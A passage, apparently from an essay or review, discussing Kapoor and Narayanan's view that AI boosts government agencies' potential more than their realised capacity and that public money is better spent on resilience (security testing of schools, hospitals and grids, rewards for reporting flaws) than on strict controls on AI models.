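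AI therefore raises an agency's potential capacity more easily than its realised capacity. The SEC already had a correct analysis of Madoff's fraud, and more analyses like it would not have helped unless somebody contacted the clearing house. An agency that wants to benefit from AI should spend much of its money on the later stages, such as testing repairs, checking evidence and deciding cases.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for this kind of resilience, including security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. They prefer it to strict controls on AI models, which a single advance that makes training cheaper could undermine. But they acknowledge that resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to work together, and that the US government is bad at this after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points.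 These bodies would still have to agree with one another even if they all had the same AI as the adversary.
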